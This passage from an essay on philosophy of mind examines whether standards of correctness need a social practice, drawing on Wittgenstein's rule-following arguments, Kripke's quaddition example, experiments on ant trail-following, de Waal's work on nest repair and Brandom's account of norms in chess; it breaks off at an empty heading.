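# Goals and standards of correctness in animals and machines: is regular behaviour enough, or is a practice needed?

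## The question, and why a pattern of behaviour seems not to settle it

In the philosophy of mind and language, a norm, or standard, is what makes behaviour correct or incorrect, whether or not the behaviour usually conforms to it. A regularity is a pattern that behaviour shows. Philosophers disagree about how norms and regularities relate, and in particular about whether a creature or machine can make mistakes without taking part in a practice, meaning an established activity in which people teach, correct, explain and justify what they do. The best-known arguments concern human speech and arithmetic, but they also matter for ants, bees, game-playing programs and language models, because people describe all of these as having goals and making mistakes, and it is not obvious what justifies those descriptions.

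Usual behaviour can differ from correct behaviour. Suppose a bus is due at 8:05 but arrives at 8:12 on nine mornings out of ten. If it arrives at 8:05 on the tenth, its arrival is unusual but correct. The standard comes from the timetable and from what the company and the passengers do with it, so a log of arrival times, however long, would not contain it. An ant has no timetable, so an observer who sees it stray from a scent trail can tell that this is unusual, but needs something more before calling it a mistake.

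Attributing a goal already brings in a standard of this sort. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), going to see a play fulfils an intention to see it, and staying at home to grade exams does not. The world can likewise match or fail to match a desire or a belief. Describing a dog as walking towards a gate and stopping short of it doesn't imply that anything has gone wrong, but adding that the dog was trying to get through the gate implies that it failed. The correctness condition of a goal or belief is what has to be the case for the goal to count as achieved or the belief as true. The term does not imply that anyone has an obligation to do anything.

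Conforming to a rule also differs from following it. A woman who walks on the left of a corridor because the light is better there conforms to a keep-left rule. To follow the rule, she would have to keep left because of the rule, so what counts as following depends largely on how one reads "because of". The philosopher Paul Boghossian requires that the person accept the rule and that this acceptance cause the behaviour in a suitable way, so that the rule explains what the person does and makes rational sense of it. Few people would think an ant meets that standard. A weaker reading might require only that the creature behaves as it does because that pattern of behaviour had good results in the past.

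### Rules that need further rules

In his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein attacked the natural idea that a rule itself makes a step correct. He described a pupil who learns to continue number series. The teacher gives the order "+2" and tests him on numbers up to 1000, and the pupil gives the expected answers. When he continues past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher objects, and the pupil replies that he went on in the same way. Perhaps he naturally understands the order as we would understand an order to add 2 until he reaches 1000, then 4 until he reaches 2000, then 6 for the next thousand. Going back over the old examples doesn't help, because they fit his understanding as well as the teacher's.

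The teacher could add a second rule for applying the first, such as "after 1000, do just what you did before". But the pupil believes he is already doing that. He can also apply the new rule in his own way, so the teacher will need a third, and explaining correctness by further rules never ends. Wittgenstein wrote that interpretations hang in the air along with whatever they interpret (§198). If every step accords with the rule on some interpretation, it also conflicts with the rule on another, and then there is neither accord nor conflict (§201).

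Appealing to whatever strikes the person as right does not seem to stop the regress. Wittgenstein imagines a diarist who writes "S" in a calendar on each day that a certain private sensation occurs (§258). The diarist has no definition of "S", only an effort of attention and a memory of having made it, and so cannot tell a correct entry from one that merely seems correct. Wittgenstein has the diarist say "Whatever is going to seem right to me is right", and concludes that there can be no talk of "right" here. A strong feeling of guidance would not help. In §237 a man runs one leg of a pair of compasses along a line and draws with the other, opening and closing the compasses with apparent precision, as if the line determined how. Nobody watching can find any regularity in this or learn to do it. Wittgenstein suggests that here one might deny that the line is a rule.

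Wittgenstein answered that there is a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that we show this grasp in what we call obeying the rule and going against it in actual cases. A person goes by a sign-post only in so far as there is a regular use of sign-posts, a custom, and he concluded that "obeying a rule" is a practice (§202). When his reasons for following a rule as he does run out, he is inclined to say, "This is simply what I do" (§217).

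This argument is the source of the practice view, which holds that standards of correctness exist only within a practice. The argument makes a strong case that correctness needs something independent of how things seem to the one acting. A practice supplies that, but the argument does not show that nothing else could. The diary is an unusually favourable example, because by design there is nothing outside the diarist's impressions to check them against. By contrast, whether there is food at the end of a trail does not depend on how things seem to an ant. The problem with the ant is what makes it true that it was after food, or that it was keeping to the trail.

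### 68 + 57

Saul Kripke gave that trouble its sharpest form in his 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*. Suppose, as Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, sets it up, that someone has so far computed only with numbers smaller than 57. Now she meets "68 + 57" and answers "125". A sceptic tells her that she should have said "5", because in the past she used "+" for a different function, quaddition:

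x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

| Problem | Addition | Quaddition |
|---|---|---|
| 12 + 10 | 22 | 22 |
| 55 + 55 | 110 | 110 |
| 68 + 57 | 125 | 5 |

Everything she has done so far fits both columns. The sceptic accepts the arithmetic, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* separates two senses of "correct". The answer 125 is arithmetically correct because it is the sum of 68 and 57. The sceptic is asking about the second sense, in which "125" is correct only if she used "+" to mean addition. The sceptic also grants her a perfect memory of everything she did and thought. Kripke agrees that the suggestion that she meant something other than addition is wild and no doubt false. But if it is false, some fact about her must make it false, and the sceptic asks which fact that is.

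She might say that she learned a method for adding x and y, which is to count out x marbles and then y marbles, combine the heaps and count all the marbles. The sceptic continues the regress of interpretations by replying that perhaps by "count" she always meant "quount", which agrees with counting for every heap she has encountered but gives 5 for this one.

These arguments extend beyond numbers and words. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boghossian pointed out that they rely only on features of content, so they apply to anything that has content. A dog that has brought back every stick so far has conformed to both "bring back sticks" and "bring back sticks until the end of March, then bury them". If it buries one in April, we cannot tell from its record whether it has broken the first rule or followed the second. This is the gerrymandering problem. Any finite stretch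 of behaviour fits indefinitely many rules, so behaviour alone cannot determine which one applies.

Most people find the March rule silly, and David Lewis thought they were basically right. He argued that adding is going on in the same way as before, while quaddition is "worse by a disjunction" and so less eligible as a thing to mean. Boghossian objected that no obvious notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. That objection is weaker for dogs and sticks than for plus signs, so Lewis's idea may work better for animals than for arithmetic. Still, finding the most natural rule that fits a dog's record does not show that the April burial was a mistake rather than a change of habit.

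### What someone would do

Another reply is that what the person means depends on what she would do, as well as what she has done. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if someone did. Likewise, perhaps she means addition because she would have answered "125" all along if anyone had asked. This is the dispositional theory of meaning, and Kripke raised three problems for it.

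One problem is that a person's dispositions are finite, as her performances are, because some numbers are too long for her to take in before she dies. The sceptic can therefore define a function, "skaddition", which agrees with addition for every pair of numbers she could handle and gives 5 beyond that. Her dispositions fit both functions. Simon Blackburn answered that a glass also has dispositions it could never show. It would break on Alpha Centauri, for example, but it would decay long before getting there. Boghossian replied that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri and still be the same sort of glass, whereas a person who could add those enormous numbers might need a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody thinks this gives her the potential to be world champion. It also doesn't help to say how she would answer if she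 had the means to carry out her intentions, because what she intends by "+" is what is in question.

The problem of error seems more serious for animals and machines, whose tasks are mostly not infinite. Suppose Smith never carries a digit, so he reliably answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. We want to say that he is adding badly, but if he means whatever he is disposed to do, he is performing some other function perfectly. Jared Warren has tried to repair the dispositional theory by counting only the answers people give when they are clear-headed, not drunk or exhausted, and by requiring that the share of wrong sums shrink towards zero as the number of problems grows. This deals with slips, but not obviously with Smith, who fails to carry even when he is sober and well rested. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Warren must also rule out, without assuming that she means addition,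 the possibility that someone who consistently gives sums means some other function and keeps getting it wrong. A defender of dispositions could fairly reply that the theory denies exactly this possibility. The sceptic will then ask why this is the right way to derive meanings from dispositions.

The last problem is normativity, and Kripke thought that almost all the others came down to it. If she meant addition, she *should* answer "125", whether or not she *will*. Boghossian (1989) wrote in *The Rule-Following Considerations* that a disposition to use a word in a certain way implies at most that one will use it that way. People can be disposed to use words incorrectly.

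### Does "correct" imply "ought"?

This "should" has caused a long dispute, and many disagreements about animals and machines depend on it. Everyone in the dispute accepts that if "green" means green for a speaker, then she applies the word correctly to a thing if and only if the thing is green. Those who follow Kripke in holding that meaning is normative want to conclude from this that there is something she ought to do.

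The conclusion is hard to state. If she ought to apply "green" to a thing if and only if it is green, she seems to have a duty to call every green thing green, which, as Anandi Hattiangadi noted, nobody could do. Daniel Whiting, who defends the normative view, proposed that she ought to apply the word *only if* the thing is green. Critics answered that this implies only that she has no duty to call a red thing green, which leaves open that she may. Whiting then proposed a permission instead of a duty, so that she may apply "green" to a thing if and only if it is green.

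Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss object to the inference itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009), they and other critics hold that "correct" here only sorts uses into two kinds, such as the true and the false, which doesn't imply that anyone ought to produce one kind rather than the other. If a speaker ought to produce the true ones, that is because of a further norm, such as a duty to be truthful, or because she wants to be understood. Whiting answers that "correct" ordinarily is a normative word, and that the obligation is real but can be outweighed, as when there is good reason to lie. Hattiangadi raises the case where neither the speaker nor her audience cares about truth. A genuine obligation, even a weak one, should not vanish because people lack a desire, yet none seems to remain here. Whiting replies that there is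 still a violation, but not a very serious one. The two sides seem to be reporting different intuitions.

Boghossian has since taken a position between them. In *The Normativity of Meaning Revisited*, he imagines someone who means addition by "+" and wants to mislead her audience about 68 + 57. She ought to say something incorrect, so correctness does not by itself imply an "ought". He still counts correctness as normative in a lighter sense, because calling something correct evaluates it against a standard. A false belief is defective even when, given misleading evidence, the thinker ought to have formed it. He also doubts that this lighter normativity refutes dispositional theories, which might explain it by the difference between how someone does respond and how she would respond under ideal conditions.

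The liar's case seems enough to show that "ought" does not follow directly from "correct". Kripke, too, said only that she should answer "125" *if* she intends to accord with what she meant before. The difference matters a great deal for animals and machines. If every standard binds someone, a standard for ants requires something that an ant ought to do, and it is hard to see what could put an ant under an obligation. But if a standard needs only a condition that a performance can meet or miss, there may still be standards for ants. The problem of error involves only this weaker idea, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it requires a theory to leave room for mistakes, not to account for duties. So someone who says that an ant can go wrong and someone who denies it may not be contradicting each other, because they may mean different things by a standard.

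### What might need a practice

The claim that correctness "needs a practice" can mean at least three things, and an argument for one of them is easily mistaken for an argument for all.

The claim that standards of correctness need a practice may be a claim about observers. Calling a bird's nest badly built takes concepts, and people acquire those through teaching and correction. This is plausible, but it shows little about what makes the nest badly built. People also need a practice of measuring before they can say that a mountain is 3,000 metres high, but the mountain's height does not depend on that practice. Some of Wittgenstein's remarks seem to be about observers too. He imagines an explorer among people whose sounds have no regular connection with what they do, although their activities fall into confusion if someone gags them. He says there is not enough regularity for *us* to call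 it language (§207). The remark also shows that he thought regularity mattered, since without it we could not find rules at all.

It may instead be a claim about whether the standard exists. A mountain has a height whether or not anyone measures it, but nobody could be offside before football existed. Much of the dispute is about whether the standards for foraging, bee dances and playing Go are more like offside or the mountain's height.

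The claim that a practice is needed may instead be about the subject, the creature or system whose behaviour is in question. A toddler who pushes a white pawn two squares forward has made a legal opening move by the standards of chess, which exist whether or not the toddler knows them, but the toddler is not following those standards. Taking part in a practice might be necessary for following a rule even if a subject's behaviour can be correct or incorrect without it.

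The main views differ over which of these claims to accept, and over what could do the work in place of a practice:

- Regularism holds that a norm is nothing more than a regularity in behaviour or in dispositions to behave. The dispositional theory of meaning is a sophisticated relative.
- The practice view makes standards depend on teaching, correcting and justifying. The community view adds that several people must share the practice.
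- Robert Brandom holds that people institute norms by treating one another as committed or entitled to things. His aim, as Salis (2019), in *Implicit Norms*, describes it, is to escape the regress of rules without falling back on merely regular behaviour.
- Wilfrid Sellars described pattern-governed behaviour, which occurs because of its place in a pattern although the creature does not have the pattern in mind. It is more than conforming to a rule and less than following one with understanding.
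- Ruth Millikan looks to proper function, which is what selection favoured a trait or mechanism for doing. A mechanism can have a function and fail to perform it.
- Hannah Ginsborg starts from primitive normativity, a creature's own sense that a response fits what came before, without any grasp of a rule that it accords with.
- Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is a strategy of prediction. One treats a system as having beliefs and goals and as acting rationally on them, and the attribution earns its keep if the predictions come out well.
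- Non-reductionists such as Barry Stroud and John McDowell think it a mistake to try to build meaning out of anything more basic.

Each of these views looks strongest on the examples its defenders chose, so asking the same three questions about every case is more informative. The first is where the standard would come from. For the bus, it comes from the timetable and the people who use it. For an animal or a program, it might come from an evolutionary history, a training process, a designer or the observer's own interests. The second question is what would count as a mistake, rather than as something merely rare or as success at some other task. An answer has to explain why the dog's April burial, or Smith's 28, is or is not a mistake. The third question is whether the subject itself, others of its kind, or only an outside observer could recognise the mistake.

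## An ant on a scent trail

In many ant species, a worker that finds food marks the ground with pheromone, a chemical signal, on its way home. Other workers follow the scent to the food and add marks of their own, and in some species thousands of ants can be on the move within a couple of minutes. An observer will naturally say that an ant on the trail is keeping to it and that an ant that wanders off has lost it, which sounds like a mistake. How closely ants keep to trails bears on whether it is one.

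Poissonnier, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Pheromone trail following is not modulated by previous visit to food location*, tested this with the black garden ant, *Lasius niger*. They made artificial trails from ants' trail glands, crushed and dissolved in a solvent. In one experiment, each ant came to a Y-shaped fork where one arm carried the gland extract and the other only the solvent. Some ants were leaving the nest and others were returning to it, and about half of each group had already found sugar water. Of 398 ants, 348 (87.4%) took the scented arm. Neither the direction of travel nor having already found food made a detectable difference.

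In the other experiment, an ant walked along a runway of either 20 or 100 centimetres, then climbed through a hole onto a sheet of A4 paper with a line of extract or plain solvent running across it. There were 26 ants for each combination. The researchers expected ants that had walked further to follow the scent more closely, because getting lost is worse far from home. The ants spent more time within a centimetre of the line when it was scented, but the length of the runway had no effect on this. They could probably tell the two distances apart, because ants of this species deposit more pheromone for food at 100 centimetres than at 20.

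So a steady share of ants in this species, a little under nine in ten, follow the trail. An ant that remembers a route well may go by memory instead, depending on how strong the trail is. Ants can also learn to ignore pheromone that keeps leading to places without a reward, although they apparently cannot learn to avoid it. The ants that ignore trails do not seem to be a special class of explorers, since in an earlier test, ants that had ignored a trail were no more likely than the others to ignore it again an hour later.

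### How an ant turns

Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues (2012), in *Individual rules for trail pattern formation in Argentine ants (Linepithema humile)*, measured the response more finely. They let groups of 1,000 workers explore an empty arena one metre across, for an hour at a time, in twelve trials. Pheromone is invisible, so they estimated how much there was at each spot by counting how often ants had passed over it. They then compared the estimated amounts just ahead of an ant, to its left (L) and to its right (R), with the turn it took next. About 600,000 such observations fitted a simple formula:

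average turning angle = A × (L − R) / (L + R)

The constant A is about 35 degrees, which is how far an ant turns on average when all the pheromone is on one side. With 300 units on the left and 100 on the right, the average turn is about 17 degrees to the left. The average is the same with 3,000 and 1,000 units, because only the proportion matters. Individual turns vary widely around this average, with a standard deviation also of about 35 degrees. If the variation is roughly normal, an ant with three times as much scent on its left will turn right about three times in ten.

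The formula doesn't make a turn to the right a mistake. Together with its noise, it predicts that ants will make such turns, and roughly how often. The same goes for the 50 ants that took the unscented arm of the fork. Regularism runs into the problem of error again here, because an ant that is disposed to follow a scented arm 87% of the time acts on that disposition both when it follows and when it doesn't. The frequencies do not justify a regularist in treating trail-following as the norm and the other 13% as lapses from it. Poissonnier and colleagues suggest that a stable share of non-followers might help a colony combine quick recruitment with flexibility. If this speculation is right, an ant that strays is helping its colony.

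The Argentine ants also provide a real and fairly tame example of gerrymandering. Earlier researchers had watched colonies choose between two branches of a bridge, and had described the choice by a different rule:

probability of going left = (h + L)² / ((h + L)² + (h + R)²)

Here h is a threshold below which the scent hardly matters. If h is negligible and the left branch has twice as much pheromone as the right, an ant goes left four times in five, whereas a proportional response would give two times in three. The response in the turning formula is proportional, but Perna and colleagues showed that proportional turning plus noise produces a similar curve at a fork, so the data from the bridges fit either rule about equally well. Closer measurement of individual ants then gave a reason to prefer one of them. Biologists can therefore make progress on which rule describes an ant's mechanism,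 but more measurements of the same kind would not show that the ant goes wrong when it departs from the rule.

### Kusch's argument

The philosopher Martin Kusch holds that an ant on a trail is not following a rule. He argued this in *Normativity and Community*, a chapter of his 2002 book *Knowledge by Agreement*, and repeated it in nearly the same words in *Intersubjectivity and assertability conditions*, a chapter of *A Sceptical Guide to Meaning and Rules* (2006).

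Kusch was responding to an example that Blackburn (1984), in *The Individual Strikes Back*, took from Michael Dummett. In it, a man who has been alone on an island since birth learns to solve a Rubik's cube, perhaps with the help of diagrams he has made. Blackburn found it natural to say that the man follows principles. Kusch replied that the man's marks might merely cause him to turn the cube in ways that we would call solving it. Ants also leave marks that lead them back to food, and Kusch expected his readers to agree that ants do not follow rules. He used the ants to show that being guided by external marks is not enough for following a rule, not to argue against anyone who thinks that ants have standards. This may explain why he spends only a few sentences on them.

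The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Odour marks may well guide the ant.
2. For us to regard someone as a rule-follower, we must be able to think of "correct" and "incorrect", or analogues of them, as concepts that this individual possesses.
3. We know how people acquire these concepts and where they use them, namely in teaching and training, and in justifying themselves to others and negotiating with them.
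4. We have no idea how ants could acquire them.
5. So we would not regard ants as rule-followers.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Kusch supports it with the example of the London Underground, where signs tell people to stand on the right on escalators. Many tourists cannot read the signs but stand on the right anyway. Kusch says they merely conform to the rule, because someone who follows a rule must know at some level what she is supposed to do. That seems right about the tourists, but the premise also requires a rule-follower to have a general concept of correctness, and the example doesn't support this. Someone might know what she is supposed to do on an escalator without having that concept.

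The argument depends on what Kusch would accept as an "analogue". If a creature only has to register a mismatch and correct for it, an ant might have an analogue without any teaching. Kristin Andrews and Evan Westra have suggested that social insects might even feel that something is wrong when they stray from a route. If an analogue must be something a creature can use to justify what it does, no ant has one, but then the second premise already contains the practice view and the argument cannot be used to support it.

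The step from the third premise to the fourth is also weak. Even if people acquire the concept of correctness in one way, there may be other ways to acquire it. People use maps and milestones to learn how far they are from home, while ants estimate the distance from their steps and from the flow of images past their eyes. Before this was discovered, not knowing how ants could do it would have been poor evidence that they couldn't. Similarly, not knowing how ants could acquire a concept is poor evidence that they lack it, although the example doesn't show that they have any concepts.

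A better reason to accept Kusch's conclusion about trails is that we don't need to attribute such concepts to the ant to explain its behaviour. The ant's next turn depends on the scent ahead, with a lot of noise, and also attributing a concept of the correct turn to the ant would not help us predict the turn. Memory and learning complicate this picture, but so far they do not seem to require the concept either.

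### Can the ant go wrong anyway?

If the argument works, it shows that the ant does not follow a rule, but not that no standard applies to the ant. The rule about escalators still applies to the tourist who knows no English. Kusch wants the stronger conclusion that no standard applies to the ant. In a footnote he says that his point about concepts also blocks Ruth Millikan's attempt to derive norms from biological functions, and he quotes the sociologist David Bloor, for whom the actors' own awareness of norms is "constitutive of their very existence as norms".

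Bloor's claim is a separate and much more ambitious premise. It fits the escalators and chess, because people who know the rules can apply them to people who don't. It rules out standards for ants, since no ant is aware of any. But someone who thinks that functions supply standards denies this claim, so it needs a defence that does not depend on examples from human institutions. The idea that rule-followers need the concept of correctness does not provide that defence, because one can accept it and still think that a heart that stops pumping is failing at something.

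At least two standards might apply to the ant, staying on the trail and reaching food, and an ant can meet one while failing the other. In the experiment with the sheet of paper, the scented line ran to the edge and there was no food on the sheet. Poissonnier and colleagues speak of the "accuracy" of trail following, and by that measure the ant that stayed closest to the line did best. But if the ant was trying to reach food, it failed even if it followed the line perfectly. An ant that leaves an old trail and goes by memory to a richer source strays from the trail but gets the food. So even if ants can make mistakes, it isn't obvious that leaving a trail is one. Ants can learn to ignore scent that brings no reward, which suggests that following the trail is a means to something else.

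Norman Lillegard, whom Kusch quotes with approval, objects that one move may get the man with the cube from A to B where another fails, but there could be nothing "correct" about getting to B, however satisfying or useful it might be. Applied to ants, the objection would be that failing to reach food is bad for the ant but not incorrect. If "correct" has to mean what it means in a classroom, Lillegard is right. But a goal needs only a correctness condition and some reason for saying that the ant's trip was aimed at meeting this condition rather than another. The condition is easy to supply, since either there is food at the end or there isn't. It is harder to find the reason, and the trail experiments don't provide one. An ant that gives up on an unrewarded trail may be looking for food, or sugar may simply have changed how strongly the scent affects it. To choose between these descriptions,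 we have to appeal to something else, such as what natural selection favoured trail following for.

### Rules about ants

Biologists write as if ants followed rules. Lorini, Grasso and Loi (2024), in *Are ants not only ‘social insects’, but also ‘nomic insects’?*, collected examples from research on traffic, nest building, the division of labour and the structures that ants make out of their own bodies. For instance, when a flood reaches a fire ants' nest, the ants link together into a floating raft, and researchers have explained the raft's growth by three rules. One is "Do not move if ants are on top of you." Under the other two, an ant on top of others keeps moving short distances in random directions, and it stops and links up when it reaches a free space beside ants that are not moving.

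These are worded as orders, but it is doubtful that any ant is under orders. Lorini and colleagues use a distinction between descriptive and prescriptive rules that the primatologist Frans de Waal drew in the 1990s. A scientist formulates a descriptive rule to capture a regularity. A prescriptive rule is one that the members of a species themselves conform to, and it has what de Waal called an "ought" quality. It makes sense to speak of an animal violating a rule only if the rule is prescriptive.

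By this test the rules for rafts look descriptive. The researchers supported them by showing that they accurately predicted how fast a raft grows. If an ant walked off with other ants on its back, that would be evidence against the first rule, and nobody would conclude that the ant had disobeyed it. The priority rules for leaf-cutting ants on a narrow trail, such as giving way to an ant carrying a load, belong to a model in which the ants are self-propelled particles. The biologist Deborah Gordon even writes a rule in the first person, as if a forager were saying that it remains likely to go out if it meets a returning patroller every so often. Her evidence, that foragers become less likely to go out when they do not meet patrollers, is good evidence for the probability but does not support the use of "I".

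Something in an Argentine ant must respond to the proportion of scent on its two sides, so the turning formula describes a mechanism that produces the turns and is not just a summary of them. In that sense one could say the rule is in the ant. But a mechanism can work as a formula describes without containing anything that represents how the ant ought to turn.

The best candidates for prescriptive rules are probably elsewhere in the colony. Rachel Powell, whom Lorini and colleagues discuss, finds social norms in the way some insects police one another over matters such as who lays eggs. In these cases other members of the colony respond to a departure, not only a biologist with a model. But Powell also describes the policing in terms of chemical cues and fixed, though context-sensitive, patterns of action, so we would still have to ask whether a worker that interferes with an egg-layer is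 responding to a breach of a rule or only to a smell. Poissonnier and colleagues tested ants walking alone, so their experiments don't show whether nestmates respond to an ant that strays.

### The template of a nest

Lorini and colleagues distinguish three hypotheses about ants:

- No norm ever guides an ant. They place Kusch here, and think that people generally take this view for granted.
- Ants sometimes act on full norms, which have something like the form of a sentence, for example "If you find a small hole in the ground, enlarge it."
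- Ants do not act on full norms, but they are sensitive to departures from a simpler model of how things ought to be, which does not have the form of a sentence.

They don't choose between the three hypotheses, though they want to make it plausible that ants have some capacity of this kind. The evidence for the second hypothesis is not strong, because it is mostly the rules that biologists write down. The third hypothesis comes from de Waal's work on repair.

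In *Natural normativity* (2014), de Waal observed that spiders usually mend a damaged web by filling the holes and tightening the threads, and that ants start repairing a disturbed nest at once. He concluded that a template of how the structure ought to look guides these animals and motivates them to repair it when it deviates from that ideal. He did not assume that the animals feel an obligation, or that every member of a large colony has a conception of the whole nest.

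The second concession causes trouble for the template. The ant researchers Bert Hölldobler and Edward O. Wilson held that a single ant has no mental model of the whole nest. Ants build largely by responding to work that other ants have already done. When one ant moves a piece of soil, the change prompts the next ant to add or remove more, so ants can build a complex nest without any of them having a plan of it. If so, the whole nest "as it ought to look" may exist only in the observer's mind. The colony does restore the nest, but this doesn't show that it has a template, since a marble pushed up the side of a bowl also returns to the bottom without one.

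Lorini and colleagues therefore suggest that the ant's model might be much smaller. An ant might perceive a depression in the ground as a mismatch with a model of its immediate surroundings, and fill it in. This is possible, but hard to reconcile with their example of a full norm, in which an ant that finds a small hole makes it bigger. Ants may well do both in different circumstances. But if filling a hole shows that the ant had a model of level ground, then enlarging one equally shows that it had a model of a larger hole. If we can infer a model in this way from any behaviour, the model doesn't explain the behaviour.

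An experimenter could get better evidence by interfering with the work in unusual ways. If an ant has a model of a finished wall, it should add soil when the wall is too low, remove soil when it is too high, and stop at about the same height in both cases. If it only responds to a cue, such as the scent of freshly worked soil, the experimenter should be able to keep it building by putting that scent on a finished wall. Even the first result would leave open whether the ant has a standard of correctness of its own, because a thermostat also corrects in both directions, and the temperature at which it stops is right only because somebody wanted the room at that temperature.

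De Waal might reply that he has already defined normativity as adherence to an ideal or standard. Kaufmann (2024) notes in *Normativity in the Wild* that repair counts as a primitive form of normativity if one accepts such a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Normativity* (2026) describes disputes about norms in animals as depending as much on concepts as on evidence about particular species. Kusch could accept everything de Waal observed about webs and nests, and even the existence of a template, and still deny that the animals follow rules, because he requires a grasp of correctness and de Waal does not. They disagree about the facts only if de Waal's "ideal" is something the ant itself treats as a standard, and nest repair doesn't show that it is.

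## People who move chess pieces but have no games

Ants differ from people in so many ways that it is hard to say which difference matters. Wittgenstein described a case with fewer differences. In §200 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, two people from a tribe that has no games sit down at a chessboard and go through the moves of a game of chess. They even have "all the appropriate mental accompaniments", so perhaps one of them winces when he loses his queen. A film of them would look like a film of two members of a chess club. If playing chess requires a practice, they are not playing it, and they should lack something that the club members have.

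Wittgenstein grants that if we saw the pair moving the pieces, we would say they were playing chess. His doubts begin with a variation in which they yell and stamp their feet instead, in a way that suitable rules would translate into a game of chess. He asks what right we would have to call this a game, and doesn't answer.

With a long enough codebook, in which the first noise stands for White's first move, the second for Black's reply and so on, any eighty noises, even traffic noises, can be translated into a game of eighty moves. Such a translation shows nothing about the people who make the noises. If a short codebook, fixed in advance, turned every evening's yelling into a legal game, that could hardly be an accident. But we would have found a regularity in their yelling, and we would still need a reason to call a yell that broke the pattern an illegal move.

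Wittgenstein calls playing chess a custom in §199, and in §197 he says that the connection between saying "Let's play a game of chess" and the rules of chess lies in the list of rules, the teaching of the game and the day-to-day practice of playing it. In §204 he allows that he could invent a game that nobody ever plays, but asks whether someone could have done this if mankind had never played any games. So perhaps it matters more that the pair in §200 have no games at all than that nobody taught them chess.

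In §205 an imagined opponent objects that intentions don't need customs, and that two people could play chess in a world without other games, even if something interrupted them just after they began. Wittgenstein responds by asking how the rules of chess are present in the mind of someone who intends to play it. This seems to be the right question. If what goes through the pair's minds includes a real intention to play chess, they probably are playing, but the example has then assumed the grasp of rules that we wanted to understand. If they only have certain feelings, the same feelings could accompany many different games.

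It also helps to ask how the tribespeople would respond to an illegal move. In a chess club, the opponent would object and the player would put the piece back. If the tribespeople did the same, I suspect most readers would agree that they had a game, however they came by it. If the opponent carried on as if nothing had happened, this would be less clear. A film of a flawless match doesn't show which they would do, because it contains no mistakes to respond to.

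### How a bishop can go wrong

A bishop in chess is a piece that moves only diagonally, and someone who denies this doesn't know what a bishop is. Gustafsson (2014), in *Wittgenstein on using language and playing chess*, draws a puzzle from this. Suppose the piece that started on c1 moves to b3. We would say that a bishop has moved illegally. But if its permitted moves were all that made a piece a bishop, we could equally say that a knight had moved legally. Even a move that no chess piece can make, such as c1 to d7, would not be clearly illegal, because nothing would make the object a chess piece rather than a bit of wood pushed across a board.

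Gustafsson's solution is that a piece's career in the game determines what it is. Whatever starts on c1 is a bishop and remains one, regardless of its shape or material. Players who are one piece short can agree that there is a bishop on an empty square and remember where it goes. Players who use a gold figurine as the queen and a hat as the king can swap the two objects if the figurine proves too heavy for the queen's long moves, and the king and queen stay where they are. But players cannot decide halfway through that a bishop is now a knight. Only a pawn becomes a different piece, when it reaches the far side of the board.

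This explains how chess players can tell an illegal move from a legal one, but it helps less with the tribe. On film, swapping the figurine and the hat looks like two pieces changing places, and the film doesn't rule out a game in which bishops can become knights, much as pawns can become queens.

### Forty legal moves

Brandom builds his account of norms on this kind of difficulty. In the first chapter of *Making It Explicit* (1994), he first rejects what he calls regulism, the view that all norms are explicit rules. His reason is Wittgenstein's regress of rules. A player can misread the chess rule book, and any further rule for reading it can be misread too. Brandom concludes that some performances must be correct or incorrect in practice before anyone states a rule.

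He then asks whether these more basic norms could simply be regularities. Suppose the tribespeople have made 40 moves, counting each player's turn as one, and every move was legal in chess. White's bishop from c1 is now on e3, the squares around it are empty, and it is White's turn. A second game, which we can call switch chess, has the same rules as chess up to move 40, but its bishops move only as knights do from move 41 onwards.

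| | Chess | Switch chess |
|---|---|---|
| Moves 1 to 40, as played | Legal | Legal |
| Move 41: bishop from e3 to f4 | Legal | Illegal |
| Move 41: bishop from e3 to f5 | Illegal | Legal |

The record fits both games equally well, so it cannot show which of the two possible moves would be a mistake. *Making it Implicit* (Hattiangadi, 2003) quotes Brandom's conclusion that there is "simply no such thing as *the* pattern or regularity" that past behaviour exhibits. Past behaviour always fits many patterns, so someone who says that move 41 broke the pattern has already chosen one of them.

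Brandom quickly rejects an appeal to what the players are disposed to do, because of the problem of error. Hattiangadi thinks he rejects it too quickly, and her criticism of Brandom's own account depends partly on that objection.

### Beating people with sticks

A more promising idea is that a norm exists where a community punishes departures from it. Brandom borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher John Haugeland about creatures who live together but don't yet have language or concepts. They can respond differently to different things, and they can beat one another with sticks. Suppose some of them stand around the chessboard and hit anyone who moves a bishop off its diagonal. Unlike in the film of the flawless match, there is now a difference between what players usually do and what the group treats as correct, because a common move can still bring a beating.

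But the beatings are also a stretch of behaviour. If the onlookers have hit a player all twelve times a bishop left its diagonal, and all twelve came before move 41, they may have been enforcing either chess or switch chess. If we knew how they were disposed to hit people, we could predict what they will do at move 41, but we still wouldn't know whether they will be right to do it.

The onlookers who hit players for their moves could be wrong. Chess has a rare pawn capture, *en passant*, in which a pawn takes an enemy pawn that has just advanced two squares to land beside it. People who have never seen it often think it is cheating. If an onlooker hits a player for capturing *en passant*, we want to say that the player moved correctly and the onlooker made the mistake. But if a move is wrong just because it draws a beating, then the player's move was wrong. Adding a second group who hit the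 onlookers for undeserved beatings doesn't solve the problem, because the second group could be wrong too.

Brandom argues that sanctions must themselves be correct or incorrect, so sanctioning behaviour regularly is not enough for a norm. He describes the result as norms all the way down. Some sanctions consist of changing what someone is allowed to do. In his example, the group punishes an offender by forbidding him to attend a weekly festival, which punishes him only if the others treat his attendance as improper. Losing at chess is a sanction of this kind, because it hurts someone only as an event in a game.

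On this account, correctness depends on the commitments and entitlements that people attribute to one another. For example, someone who says a thing is red commits herself to its being coloured and not blue, and others can hold her to that. Brandom calls norms "creatures of ours", but he doesn't think we can describe the activity that creates them without words like "correct".

### What was John punished for?

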